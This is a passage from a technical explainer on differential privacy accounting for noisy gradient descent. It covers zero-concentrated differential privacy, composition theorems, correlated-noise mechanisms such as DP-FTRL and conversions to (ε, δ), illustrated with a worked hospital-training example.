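Every row holds for the same step, but no row implies the others. For example, a very different algorithm also satisfies the last row, (0.05, 0.0000007). With probability 0.0000007 it publishes the patient's record, and otherwise it answers a yes-or-no question about the patient, truthfully 51.2 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.03 this algorithm needs a δ of about 0.010, more than a hundred times what the Gaussian step needs. An analysis that keeps only the last row's pair must allow for this worse algorithm at every step, which is partly why the older composition proofs required more noise.

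The full curve can be computed from ρ only if the noise is known to be Gaussian. Other algorithms with the same ρ can be easier to attack. Chen, Pandey and Awan measure the difference with Gaussian differential privacy, which requires that telling two neighbouring datasets apart is at least as hard as telling N(0, 1) from N(μ, 1), where μ is now the privacy parameter. A Gaussian step satisfies this with μ = √(2ρ). They prove that the smallest μ guaranteed for every ρ-zCDP algorithm lies between √(πρ) and √(8ρ). It is about 25 per cent larger than the Gaussian step's μ when ρ is small, and up to twice as large when ρ is large.

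The worst case for a given ρ is randomised response, a survey method for sensitive questions in which each person gives the true yes-or-no answer with a fixed probability above one half and the false answer otherwise. At ρ = 1, an attacker who weighs both kinds of mistake equally guesses the right dataset 76 per cent of the time against Gaussian noise, but 82 per cent of the time against randomised response. A training report that gives ρ should therefore also name the type of noise.

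### Concentration around the mean

Dwork and Rothblum's earlier definition, often called mean-concentrated differential privacy, has two parameters. The average loss must be at most m, and the loss must stay close to its own average in the sense that

E[exp(λ(Z − E[Z]))] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2) for every real λ.

A Gaussian step satisfies it with m = ρ and τ = √(2ρ), which are 0.0001 and 0.0141 for the hospital. For this noise, the parameters of either definition determine those of the other.

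The two definitions behave differently under post-processing. Any computation that merges several outputs into one averages their likelihood ratios p/q. This averaging never increases the Rényi divergence, because the function x^α is convex for α > 1, so post-processing never increases ρ. But it also lowers the average loss, so deviations from that average, which the other definition measures, can grow.

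As an extreme case, suppose Δ = 4σ, so that, in units of σ, the output is N(4, 1) on the real data and N(0, 1) on the neighbouring dataset. The loss has mean 8 and standard deviation 4. Suppose we then publish only whether the output is above 4. The answer is yes half the time on the real data and about 3 times in 100,000 on the neighbouring dataset. The loss is now 9.67 for a yes and −0.69 for a no, with equal probability, so its mean falls to 4.49 but its standard deviation rises to 5.18. Since τ can never be smaller than the standard deviation, the guarantee with m = 8 and τ = 4 no longer holds, even though the published answer contains less information than the original output. Under zCDP, ρ is still at most 8.

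Group privacy is also more complicated under the older definition. Dwork and Rothblum get k² growth in the group size k for Gaussian noise and for algorithms that are private with δ = 0. For arbitrary algorithms, their bound has extra low-order terms and holds only while the group size times τ is small.

### Steps with other noise

Some steps don't use Gaussian noise, and a designer may know only that they are ε-differentially private with δ = 0, which researchers call pure differential privacy. The loss of such a step always lies between −ε and ε, and this alone gives a value for ρ. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random variables, says that

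E[exp(tZ)] ≤ exp(tE[Z] + t²ε²/2).

At t = −1 the left side is 1 for every privacy loss, so the average loss E[Z] is at most ε²/2. Substituting this into the inequality gives the bound exp(t(t + 1)ε²/2), which is the zCDP condition with ρ = ε²/2. A step with ε = 0.1 therefore has ρ at most 0.005.

Steinke (2024), in *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP*, found the exact worst-case ρ for an ε-private algorithm, ρ = ε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = ε · tanh(ε/2). His proof randomly replaces each likelihood ratio with e^ε or e^(−ε), with probabilities that keep the average the same. This cannot lower the exponential moments, and the result is randomised response with a true answer e^ε times as likely as a false one. So no ε-private algorithm has a larger ρ than randomised response, which attains this value.

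Specific algorithms can have a smaller ρ than the general bound gives. The Laplace mechanism adds noise with density proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε. In units of b, changing a record shifts the output by ε, so the loss is |X + ε| − |X| for a Laplace variable X of scale 1. Its average is ε + e^(−ε) − 1. Yu-Xiang Wang conjectured in 2022 that this average is also the exact ρ, meaning that D_α/α is no larger at any higher order. Harrison and Manurangsi (October 2025) proved this in *Exact zCDP Characterizations for Fundamental Differentially Private Mechanisms*.

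They also found the exact cost for "bounded range" algorithms, whose loss for any given pair of neighbours stays within an interval of length ε. The best-known example is the exponential mechanism, which picks one option from a list and favours those with higher scores. The table compares the costs:

| Value of ρ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple bound, ε²/2 | 0.00500 | 0.500 | 8.00 |
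| Exact worst case for any ε-private step | 0.00500 | 0.462 | 3.86 |
| Laplace noise | 0.00484 | 0.368 | 3.02 |
| Worst case for bounded range | 0.00125 | 0.123 | 1.67 |

At small ε the simple bound is good enough for Laplace noise, since the exact formula is only about 3 per cent lower. At large ε the simple bound is far too high. The bounded-range formula is tighter at every ε. If the hospital chose its step size with the exponential mechanism at ε = 0.1, the choice would use as much of the privacy budget as 12.5 gradient steps, compared with 50 under the simple bound.

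When Laplace noise is added to a whole gradient, how the privacy guarantee is converted to zCDP matters much more than which formula is used. Suppose the hospital used Laplace noise with the same variance as before, so that b = 0.01. The pure guarantee depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. A change of Euclidean length 0.0002, spread evenly over 10,000 coordinates, adds up to 0.02, so the whole step is private only with ε = 2, and the exact worst-case formula gives ρ = 1.52.

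Converting one coordinate at a time gives a much smaller ρ. If coordinate j changes by cⱼ, its noisy value is private with ε = cⱼ/b and adds at most cⱼ²/(2b²) to ρ. The noise is independent across coordinates, so the total is at most Δ²/(2b²) = 0.0002. That is twice the ρ of Gaussian noise with the same variance, but about 7,600 times smaller than the ρ from converting the single ε. Laplace noise also gives a guarantee with δ = 0, but ε = 2 for one step out of a thousand is too weak to be of much use.

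The exact ρ is still unknown for several common algorithms. Harrison and Manurangsi list the sparse vector technique, which answers a long series of threshold questions and loses privacy mainly on the few that come out positive, and "report noisy max", which adds noise to a list of scores and returns the one that comes out highest. They also list randomised response with many possible answers. With up to six answers its ρ equals the average loss, as for Laplace noise, but with enough answers the largest D_α/α occurs at some order above 1, and they have only upper bounds. In all these cases ε · tanh(ε/2) is still a safe value for ρ, provided the algorithm is private with δ = 0. A step known only to satisfy some (ε, δ) with δ above zero may have an infinite loss, so no finite ρ is safe for it.

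## How the costs of successive steps add up

The zCDP parameter ρ of a training run is the sum of the ρ values of its steps. At 0.0001 per step, the hospital's 1,000 steps give a total of ρ = 0.1. The proof handles the dependence between steps by holding the earlier outputs fixed.

### Two steps, the second depending on the first

Let a be the output of the first step and b the output of the second. Suppose that the first step is ρ₁-zCDP and that the second is ρ₂-zCDP for every fixed value of a. On the real data, the joint density of the two outputs splits into the density of a and the density of b given a:

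p(a, b) = p₁(a) · p₂(b | a).

On the neighbouring dataset it splits in the same way into q₁(a) · q₂(b | a). The privacy loss of the pair is therefore a sum, Z = Z₁ + Z₂, with

Z₁ = log(p₁(a)/q₁(a)) and Z₂ = log(p₂(b | a)/q₂(b | a)).

If Z₁ and Z₂ were independent, the average of exp((α − 1)Z) would be the product of two averages. In training they are not independent, because the output a determines where the second step evaluates the gradients. A patient's gradient may be long at one θ and short at another, so a affects how much b reveals about that patient.

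The solution is to average in two stages, first over b with a held fixed, then over a:

E[exp((α − 1)Z)] = E_a[ exp((α − 1)Z₁) · E_b[exp((α − 1)Z₂) | a] ].

When a is fixed, the second step is ρ₂-zCDP, so the inner average is at most exp(α(α − 1)ρ₂) by the moment form of zCDP with t = α − 1. This bound is the same for every a, so it can move outside the outer average. That leaves the average of exp((α − 1)Z₁), which is at most exp(α(α − 1)ρ₁). The product of the two bounds is exp(α(α − 1)(ρ₁ + ρ₂)), and the same argument with the two datasets exchanged covers the other direction, so the pair of outputs is (ρ₁ + ρ₂)-zCDP. Steinke proves the result this way.

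The inner bound has to hold for every a, including values that almost never occur. A bound on average over a would not be enough, because the factor exp((α − 1)Z₁) gives the most weight to the values of a that are the strongest evidence for the real data. If those values also led to parameters where the patient's gradient was unusually long, the two losses would be large together. In gradient descent, the uniform sensitivity bound prevents this. The two average gradients differ by at most 2L/n at every permitted θ, so the second step's zCDP parameter is at most 2L²/(n²σ²) for every a.

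T steps with privacy parameters ρ₁, …, ρ_T have a combined parameter of ρ₁ + … + ρ_T. This follows by induction, with the first T − 1 outputs together as a and the last output as b. The steps may be of different kinds, as long as each has a finite ρ. The parameters must be fixed before the run, so methods that choose each step's budget as they go, such as the one in *Concentrated Differentially Private Gradient Descent with Adaptive per-Iteration Privacy Budget* (2018), need a stronger theorem.

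### Computations on the noisy outputs

Any function f of a ρ-zCDP output y is also ρ-zCDP. When f maps several outputs to the same value, the likelihood ratio p/q of that value is the average of the outputs' ratios, each weighted by the output's probability q on the neighbouring dataset. This averaging never raises the Rényi divergence.

For example, suppose f merges two outputs that are equally likely on the neighbouring dataset and have ratios 1.2 and 0.9. The merged output has ratio 1.05. At order 2, merging lowers the average of the squared ratios from 1.125 to 1.1025.

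The function f may also use its own randomness. In that case, we can draw the random numbers first and attach them to y. They have the same distribution on both datasets, so no likelihood ratio changes, and f becomes a deterministic function of the enlarged output.

### The theorem for the whole run

Suppose that no record's gradient is longer than L at any permitted θ, because of either the loss or clipping, and that θ₀ doesn't depend on the data. Then T steps of full-batch noisy gradient descent satisfy ρ-zCDP for replace neighbours with

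ρ = 2TL²/(n²σ²).

Each step satisfies zCDP with parameter at most 2L²/(n²σ²), whatever the earlier outputs were. By composition, all T noisy gradients together satisfy zCDP with parameter at most 2TL²/(n²σ²). The same guarantee holds when every intermediate model and the final model are released with the gradients, because the models are post-processing of the noisy gradients.

Solving for the noise gives the variance that a budget ρ requires:

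σ² = 2TL²/(n²ρ).

For the hospital, σ² = 2,000/(10⁸ × 0.1) = 0.0002, the value in the settings. At a fixed ρ, the standard deviation of the noise grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 4,000 steps would need about 1.4 times the standard deviation, or twice the variance, in each step. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to n.

*Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) gives the same argument using Gaussian differential privacy. Each of K steps has privacy parameter μ/√K, and the whole run has μ. Since ρ = μ²/2 for Gaussian noise, the two results agree. The hospital's run has μ ≈ 0.447, and each step has μ ≈ 0.0141.

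The noise can also differ from step to step. The total is then (2L²/n²) · Σₜ 1/σₜ², so ρ depends on the sum of the inverse variances, not on the average variance. The hospital could use a variance of 0.0003 for the first 500 steps and 0.00015 for the other 500, and ρ would still be 0.1. *Dynamic Privacy Budget Allocation Improves Data Efficiency of Differentially Private Gradient Descent* (Hong, Wang and Zhou, 2022) tracks the remaining privacy budget inside the training loop. At each step, the loop checks whether enough budget is left for that step's share. If so, it subtracts the share and releases a noisy gradient. Otherwise, training ends. The paper uses the add/remove sensitivity, L/n, so for replace neighbours the same noise gives a ρ four times as large as its formula does.

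### Operations that cost nothing extra

Most of what a practitioner adds to plain gradient descent only rearranges the noisy gradients, and is free by post-processing:

- Projection onto the permitted set, and any penalty on large parameters added after the noise.
- Momentum, which moves the parameters along a running average of recent noisy gradients.
- Adam, a popular optimiser that also rescales each coordinate by a running average of its squared noisy gradients.
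- Step-size schedules, including ones that react to the noisy gradients.
- Averaging the models from several steps, or publishing all of them.
- Stopping, or picking a checkpoint (a saved intermediate model), according to its performance on public data.

All of these must use the noisy gradient yₜ, not the exact average gₜ. Hong and colleagues' loop, for instance, applies momentum after adding the noise. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) shows that in gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, the parameters are a weighted sum of the released gradients, with smaller weights on older ones.

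Applying momentum before adding noise greatly increases the privacy cost. Suppose the hospital accumulated exact gradients with a momentum of 0.9, so that each step released g₍ₜ₎ + 0.9g₍ₜ₋₁₎ + 0.81g₍ₜ₋₂₎ + … plus the usual noise. One patient could then affect the released vector through every earlier gradient as well as the current one, so the sensitivity would approach ten times its original value. Because the privacy cost of a step grows with the square of the sensitivity, it would approach a hundred times its original value, and the total for the run would be about 9.9 instead of 0.1.

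Stopping early based on public data does not lower ρ under this theorem. If training ends at step 600, the hospital should still report 0.1, because ρ describes the algorithm, which could have continued.

### Operations that need their own share of the budget

Any decision based on a new reading of the private data is a further release, even if nobody publishes the number behind it. If a developer watches the exact training loss and stops when it flattens, the length of the run depends on the patients' data. To keep the guarantee, the hospital has to make each such reading private and add its ρ to the total.

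If the hospital publishes the exact average training loss, an attacker who knows the other patients' losses can work out the remaining one. The hospital can instead cap each patient's loss at, say, 5, so replacing one patient changes the average by at most 5/10,000 = 0.0005, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. Each report then adds 0.0005²/(2 × 0.01²) = 0.00125 to the zCDP parameter ρ. Ten reports over the run add 0.0125. Reporting at every step would add 1.25, more than twelve times as much as the training itself.

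**Setting the clipping length from raw gradient norms.** Setting C at each step to the median length of the current gradients makes the variance of the noise depend on the patients' data, because the noise is proportional to C. If one patient moves C from 1 to 1.01, the outputs on the two datasets have different variances, and the Rényi divergence in one direction is infinite at every order above about 51. zCDP requires a bound at every order, so no finite ρ is enough, however small the change in C.

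One private alternative is to release a noisy version of the fraction of gradients shorter than the current C, then raise or lower C for the next step. Replacing a patient changes this fraction by at most 0.0001. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, each release adds 0.000002 to the run's zCDP parameter, a fiftieth of what the gradient adds, for a total of 0.002 over the whole run. The new C depends only on earlier noisy outputs, so the composition rule still applies, provided the noise on the gradients changes in proportion to C. A related algorithm in *Differentially Private Non-Convex Optimization under the KL Condition with Optimal Rates* (2023) adds noise to both the average gradient and its length at every step, and the zCDP parameter for the step is the sum of the parameters for the two measurements.

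Suppose the hospital holds back 2,000 further patients and wants to choose the best of ten checkpoints by error rate on them. Replacing one of these patients changes any error rate by at most 0.0005. Publishing all ten rates with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01 treats them as one vector with sensitivity 0.0005 × √10, and adds 0.0125 to the total ρ. The exponential mechanism releases only the name of the chosen checkpoint. At ε = 0.1 it adds 0.00125, by the bounded-range formula, however many checkpoints there are. It is about 2.7 times as likely to choose a given checkpoint as one whose error rate is one percentage point higher. This is roughly as precise as the noisy rates, with a tenth of the privacy loss.

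These costs don't add to the cost of training if the training and validation patients are separate, because each patient then affects either the noisy gradients or the choice of checkpoint, but not both. The guarantee for any one person is therefore the larger of the two totals, which is 0.1 here. The hospital could make 80 such choices before the validation patients' total reached the same level. If it compared the checkpoints on the training patients instead, the costs would add.

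*Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* (Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues, 2023) explains that the rule of taking the larger total can fail with replace neighbours. The rule is safe if the data are split by position in the dataset, because a replacement then stays in the same group. But if the hospital validates on everyone admitted after June, a replacement record with a different admission date can move to the other group and change both. An algorithm that is private for replace neighbours may also publish the exact size of its dataset, and the sizes of the two groups would then reveal with certainty whether the person was admitted after June.

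If the hospital trains 20 models with different step sizes and publishes the best, the published model depends on all 20 runs. At ρ = 0.1 per run, the training alone adds up to ρ = 2, even if the hospital compares all 20 models on public data and deletes the other 19. To keep the total within 0.1, the hospital would have to limit each run to ρ = 0.005, which requires about 4.5 times as much noise. Choosing the settings beforehand on public or synthetic records adds nothing to ρ, but it helps only if those records resemble the hospital's closely enough.

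### When the sum is exact

The sum is an upper bound, and sometimes the true cost equals it. Bun and Steinke give bounds on the divergence of two outputs from both sides:

D_α(first) + min_a D_α(second | a) ≤ D_α(both) ≤ D_α(first) + max_a D_α(second | a).

If the divergence of the second step is the same for every a, the two bounds are equal and the costs add exactly. This happens with a linear loss, because its gradient doesn't depend on θ. If a patient's gradient always has length 1 and the replacement's always has length 1 in the opposite direction, the two average gradients differ by the full Δ at all 1,000 steps, and the total privacy loss has the distribution N(0.1, 0.2). An attacker who guesses optimally between the two datasets is right 58.8 per cent of the time, up from 50.3 per cent after one step. For such a loss, no better proof could lower the hospital's ρ if the attacker sees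 every noisy gradient.

For most losses, the sum overstates the privacy loss. In logistic regression at θ = 0, every patient's gradient is half as long as the feature vector, so the first step of a run that starts there has a privacy loss of 0.000025, a quarter of the nominal amount. Later gradients can be longer, but no finite θ gives a gradient of length 1. If projection keeps θ within distance 1 of the origin, no gradient is longer than 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, and the hospital may use that bound as L. With the same noise, the total privacy loss is then 0.053 instead of 0.1. However, the ball that θ is projected onto must be large enough to contain a good model.

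The average gradient shrinks towards zero as training converges, but this does not by itself reduce the privacy loss of each step. The average shrinks because the patients' gradients cancel one another. Each patient's gradient can still be large, and the privacy loss depends on the difference between two individual gradients.

The sum also overstates the privacy loss when the attacker sees only the final model. For smooth convex loss functions on a bounded set, the privacy bound in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) stops growing after a certain number of steps.

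### All the steps as a single release

There is another way to get 2TL²/(n²σ²). Stack the T average gradients as the rows of one large matrix G, and treat the run as a single release of G with Gaussian noise in every entry. Each row moves by at most Δ when one record changes, so the whole matrix moves by at most

√(Δ² + … + Δ²) = Δ√T.

The formula for one Gaussian release gives ρ = (Δ√T)²/(2σ²) = TΔ²/(2σ²), as before. For the hospital, the stacked sensitivity is 0.0002 × √1,000 ≈ 0.0063.

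This derivation has a gap because a single release fixes G before drawing any noise, whereas in training the later rows of G depend on the noise added to the earlier ones. Pillutla and colleagues present a theorem showing that, with Gaussian noise, the adaptive run has the same guarantee as the fixed one, provided that the stacked sensitivity bound holds for every fixed sequence of parameters θ₀, …, θ_{T−1}. They warn that this equivalence does not hold for every kind of noise.

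For zCDP, the reason is short enough to give here. Let δₜ be the difference between the two average gradients at step t, given the outputs so far, and let zₜ be the noise. The total privacy loss is

Z = Σₜ ( ‖δₜ‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨zₜ, δₜ⟩/σ² ).

Then exp((α − 1)Z) is the product of two factors:

exp( Σₜ [ (α − 1)⟨zₜ, δₜ⟩/σ² − (α − 1)²‖δₜ‖²/(2σ²) ] ) and exp( α(α − 1) · Σₜ ‖δₜ‖²/(2σ²) ).

The first factor averages exactly 1, because averaging over the last noise vector with the earlier ones fixed replaces its term with 1, and the same then holds for each earlier vector in turn. If the total Σₜ ‖δₜ‖² is at most s² on every possible path, the second factor is at most exp(α(α − 1)s²/(2σ²)). The whole run therefore satisfies zCDP with ρ = s²/(2σ²).

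This is slightly stronger than adding up each step's worst case, because it needs only a bound on the total squared difference along each path. The extra strength matters when the noise is no longer independent across steps.

### Noise that partly cancels itself

Without projection, the parameters after t steps equal θ₀ minus η times the sum of the first t noisy gradients, so the model's accuracy depends more on the running totals of the gradients than on any single gradient. With independent noise, the error variance of the running total grows by σ² at every step. An algorithm can reduce this growth by subtracting part of the previous step's noise from the current step. At step t, it adds wₜ − r·wₜ₋₁ to the gradient, where wₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w and r is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each running total then contains the newest noise vector in full but only a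 share 1 − r of every older one.

Researchers call such methods matrix mechanisms or, in machine learning, often DP-FTRL, after the optimisation method "follow the regularised leader". In general, the algorithm releases G + K⁻¹W, where the rows of W are the fresh noise vectors and K is an invertible lower-triangular matrix. In the example, K⁻¹ has ones on the diagonal and −r just below it, so the entry of K in row t and column u is r^(t−u) for u ≤ t.

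To find ρ, multiply the release by K. The result is KG + W, which is K times the gradients plus ordinary independent noise. Anyone can undo the multiplication, so the two forms contain the same information and have the same privacy cost. Schuchardt and Kalinin (2026), in *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation*, describe the mechanism in this way too, as post-processing of a private release of KG. The cost is therefore

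ρ = s²/(2σ_w²), where s is the largest possible length of K(G − G′),

with the length taken over all entries of the matrix, and G and G′ computed on neighbouring datasets at the same parameters.

The sensitivity s depends on how often one person's data appears. The simplest case is a single pass, in which each person contributes to only one step. G − G′ then has one non-zero row, of length at most Δ, and s is Δ times the length of the longest column of K. In the example the squared length of that column is 1 + r² + r⁴ + …, close to 1/(1 − r²) in a long run. Pillutla and colleagues work out how r affects accuracy in this setting. For 1,000 steps and ρ = 0.5, their formulas give these values per coordinate, in units of Δ²:

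| Share of the last noise cancelled, r | Variance of each fresh noise vector | Largest error variance of any running total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent noise) | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.968 | 16.1 | 32.1 |
| 1 (fresh noise on each running total) | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All three rows have the same ρ. The middle row adds far more noise to each gradient than the first, but the noise in its running totals has about 31 times less variance. The value 0.968 is 1 − 1/√1,000. Other choices of K do better, with an error that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of steps.

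Calculating ρ from the noise in each gradient alone would give a value that is far too low here. With r = 0.968, the noise on a single gradient has variance 16.1 × (1 + r²) ≈ 31.1, and the formula for one independent step would give ρ = 0.016, but the true value is 0.5. The next noisy gradient contains most of the same noise with the opposite sign, so an attacker can use it to cancel part of the noise that hides a person's contribution.

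The proof above still works when gradients depend on earlier outputs, because K is lower-triangular. Row t of KG combines gradients only up to step t, and the noise in step t uses only fresh noise drawn up to step t. Fixing the earlier outputs also fixes the parameters at which the algorithm evaluates those gradients, so the proof applies with the rows of K(G − G′) as the differences δₜ. The bound on the total is essential here. Considered alone, each row of KG could change by as much as Δ, because the changed person might have taken part at that step. Adding up these worst cases would give a bound that grows with T, whereas s² is only about 16Δ².

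When a person takes part repeatedly, the columns of K for their steps add up. Suppose each person in the example contributes to every hundredth step, ten times in all. The privacy cost is then about 10.7 times that of a single participation. It would be ten times if the columns did not overlap, but they overlap slightly because one participation still has a small influence a hundred steps later.

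In full-batch training, every step uses every record, and correlated noise has no advantage over independent noise. One record can change the sum of all T gradients by TΔ, so releasing only that sum under ρ-zCDP requires a noise variance of at least T²Δ²/(2ρ). Independent noise with variance σ² = TΔ²/(2ρ) per step gives the final sum this minimum variance. For the hospital, both the minimum and the variance from independent noise are 0.2. Pillutla and colleagues report the corresponding result for the largest error over all running totals.

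Correlated noise helps in training with small batches, particularly where the developer can't control who takes part. In an experiment that Pillutla and colleagues reproduce, a small network learned to classify CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At ε of 3 and above, correlated noise gave higher accuracy than independent noise, even though only the independent noise received privacy credit for random batches.

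Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, trains its language models on users' phones, which join a round of training only when they happen to be available, so random sampling is hard to guarantee. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) gives this as a reason for choosing DP-FTRL, which does not assume uniform sampling. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google deployed a Spanish next-word prediction model trained with DP-FTRL in February 2022, with ρ = 0.81. It was the first Gboard model with a formal privacy guarantee, which protects all of one user's contributions together. A ρ of 0.81 is about eight times the hospital's, and in the worst case for Gaussian noise it would let an attacker correctly tell which of two neighbouring datasets was used about 74 per cent of the time. By February 2023 Google used DP-FTRL for typing features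 in about ten languages and national variants, and it required differential privacy for every new Gboard language model trained on phones.

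## From ρ to (ε, δ), and how other composition rules compare

The hospital's 1,000 noisy gradients together satisfy zCDP with ρ = 0.1. Most papers on private training still report an (ε, δ) pair, so the hospital needs to convert ρ. At δ = 10⁻⁶ the simplest conversion gives ε = 2.45, and an exact calculation for Gaussian noise gives ε = 1.99. Older composition rules, which convert each step to (ε, δ) before adding, give an ε of about 20 or 91 for the same run, depending on the rule.

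### The standard conversion

The conversion bounds the probability that the total privacy loss Z is larger than ε. For any t > 0, Z exceeds ε exactly when exp(tZ) exceeds exp(tε). Markov's inequality states that a non-negative random quantity exceeds a given value with probability at most its average divided by that value. Combined with the moment form of zCDP, this gives

Pr[Z > ε] ≤ E[exp(tZ)] / exp(tε) ≤ exp(t(t + 1)ρ − tε).

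The bound holds for every t, so we can pick the best one. For ε > ρ the exponent is smallest at t = (ε − ρ)/(2ρ), where it equals −(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ). Setting exp(−(ε − ρ)²/(4ρ)) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · log(1/δ)).

The loss then exceeds ε with probability at most δ for every pair of neighbours, which implies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For the hospital, log(1/δ) is 13.8, so ε = 0.1 + 2√1.38 = 2.45. The formula holds for every δ at once, and a much smaller δ raises ε only moderately, to 2.98 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

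Steinke also gives the formula in reverse. A target (ε, δ) is met whenever

ρ ≤ (√(log(1/δ) + ε) − √log(1/δ))²,

which is slightly less than ε²/(4 log(1/δ)). For ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶ the limit is ρ = 0.0676, so by this formula the hospital would need 22 per cent more noise than it has.

### A sharper conversion

The argument above overestimates δ because it counts an output's full probability toward δ as soon as its loss passes ε. Under the definition of differential privacy, an output with loss z > ε adds only the fraction 1 − exp(ε − z) of its probability to δ, because the factor e^ε already covers the rest. If the loss exceeds ε by 0.1, that fraction is under 10 per cent.

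Steinke's sharper conversion bounds the true charge, max{0, 1 − exp(ε − z)}, directly by a multiple of exp(tz). The smallest multiple that works for every z makes the two curves touch at z = ε + log(1 + 1/t). The resulting bound on δ is the old one times

(1/(t + 1)) · (1 − 1/(t + 1))^t.

Solving for ε gives

ε = min over t > 0 of [ (t + 1)ρ + (log(1/δ) − log(t + 1))/t − log(1 + 1/t) ].

For the hospital, the best t is about 10.7, where the extra factor is 0.033. The three terms are 1.170, 1.061 and −0.089, which add up to ε = 2.14.

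No formula that uses only ρ can give a noticeably smaller ε here. Consider an algorithm that raises a flag with probability 11.7 in a million on one dataset and 1.26 in a million on its neighbour, and otherwise outputs nothing. Its Rényi divergence is below 0.1α at every order α, and only just below it near α = 11.6, so it satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.1. At δ = 10⁻⁶, its smallest valid ε is 2.14. The hospital can claim a smaller ε only by using the fact that its noise is Gaussian.

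### Basic and advanced composition

Before 2016, the usual method was to find an (ε₀, δ₀) guarantee for each step and then combine the pairs. Basic composition adds them, so T steps satisfy (Tε₀, Tδ₀)-differential privacy. To finish with δ = 10⁻⁶, the hospital must set δ₀ = 10⁻⁹ for each step. For one step with ρ = 0.0001, the standard conversion gives ε₀ = 0.0911, so the total is ε = 91.1.

Advanced composition uses the fact that losses from different steps partly cancel. In Steinke's version, T steps that each satisfy (ε₀, δ₀) together satisfy (ε, Tδ₀ + δ′) with

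ε = ½Tε₀² + ε₀√(2T · log(1/δ′)).

The hospital must now divide its δ between the steps and the sum, and an even split is close to the best choice. Half of δ goes to the steps, which gives δ₀ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and ε₀ = 0.0927, and the other half is δ′ = 5 × 10⁻⁷. The two terms are then 4.3 and 15.8, so ε = 20.1. The original 2010 theorem has Tε₀(e^ε₀ − 1) as its first term, which is about twice as large and raises the total to 24.8. If ε₀ comes from the common textbook formula for one Gaussian release, ε₀ = √(2 log(1.25/δ₀)) · Δ/σ, basic composition gives a total of 91.5 and the 2010 theorem gives 24.9.

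A guarantee of ε = 20.1 is nearly meaningless because e^ε is about 500 million, yet the same run also satisfies ε = 1.99.

### What the older rules throw away

The privacy loss of one hospital step has standard deviation 0.0141. The pair (0.0927, 5 × 10⁻¹⁰) means only that the loss is almost always between −0.0927 and 0.0927. A composition theorem that starts from this pair must allow for a loss that is at one end of that interval or the other in every step. The standard deviation would then be about 6.6 times the true one, and the variance about 43 times.

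Steinke's proof of advanced composition uses zCDP itself, so the waste is easy to measure. Leaving aside the δ₀ allowances, the proof treats each step as pure ε₀-DP, assigns it ρ = ½ε₀², adds these values over the steps, and converts the sum. For the Gaussian step here, ½ε₀² is 0.0043, while the true ρ is 0.0001.

The loss also shows up as a repeated logarithm. The conversion of a single step puts a factor √log(1/δ₀) into ε₀. The conversion of the sum multiplies this by √log(1/δ′). The leading term of the total is therefore

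2√(2ρ · log(1/δ₀) · log(1/δ′)),

compared with 2√(ρ · log(1/δ)) when the conversion happens once. The extra factor is about √(2 log(1/δ₀)), or 6.5 for the hospital. Bun and Steinke used the same comparison, with a series of noisy averages in place of gradients, to show that advanced composition is not tight even for simple Gaussian noise.

Basic composition wastes more, because it assumes that every step reaches its largest loss in the same direction. For the hospital's run, a total loss of 91.1 lies more than 200 standard deviations above the mean. Under pure differential privacy, with δ = 0, basic composition cannot be improved in general. In Steinke's example of k releases with Laplace noise, some outputs do have a loss of kε₀, but only when all k noise draws fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Allowing even a tiny δ lets us ignore these outputs.

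Choosing the per-step pair more carefully helps only a little. The exact curve for one Gaussian step gives ε₀ = 0.0701 at δ₀ = 10⁻⁹, and basic composition then gives ε = 70.1. With the pair chosen the same way, advanced composition gives 14.8. Steinke proves that any algorithm satisfying (ε₀, δ₀) is a post-processed version of one extreme algorithm, which reveals the dataset with probability δ₀ and otherwise answers by randomised response. With the pairs available to the hospital, a thousand runs of that extreme algorithm have an ε of about 13, so no theorem that uses only the pairs can guarantee less. Bun and Steinke also point out that when the steps have different pairs, computing the best combined guarantee exactly is intractable in general.

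The table compares the rules at δ = 10⁻⁶ when the noise per step stays at the hospital's level and only the number of steps changes:

| Rule | 100 steps (ρ = 0.01) | 1,000 steps (ρ = 0.1) | 10,000 steps (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic composition, standard per-step pair | 8.59 | 91.1 | 961 |
| Basic composition, exact per-step pair | 6.37 | 70.1 | 760 |
| Advanced composition, standard per-step pair | 5.10 | 20.1 | 100 |
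| Advanced composition, exact per-step pair | 3.75 | 14.8 | 72.0 |
| zCDP, standard conversion | 0.753 | 2.45 | 8.43 |
| zCDP, sharper conversion | 0.622 | 2.14 | 7.77 |
| Exact value for Gaussian noise | 0.575 | 1.99 | 7.29 |

Under basic composition, ε grows slightly faster than T because δ₀ must shrink as T grows. Under zCDP, ε grows roughly with √T while ρ is small, and the term ρ, which is proportional to T, dominates only when ρ is well above 10. Under advanced composition, ε also grows roughly with √T at first, but the linear term is 43 times too large, so it matters much sooner. At 10,000 steps it makes up almost half of the total ε.

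In practice a developer fixes ε and adjusts the noise, so a loose rule requires more noise and lowers accuracy. The hospital's current noise is enough to claim ε = 2 for its 1,000 steps if it uses the exact value. The sharper zCDP conversion would require 7 per cent more noise, and the standard one 22 per cent more. Advanced composition with the standard per-step pair would require about 8 times the current noise, and basic composition more than 45 times.

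### The exact value and Gaussian differential privacy

The last row of the table comes from treating all 1,000 steps as one Gaussian release, as in the previous section. The run is then at least as hard to attack as a single draw from one of two unit Gaussians whose means differ by

μ = Δ√T/σ = √(2ρ) ≈ 0.447.

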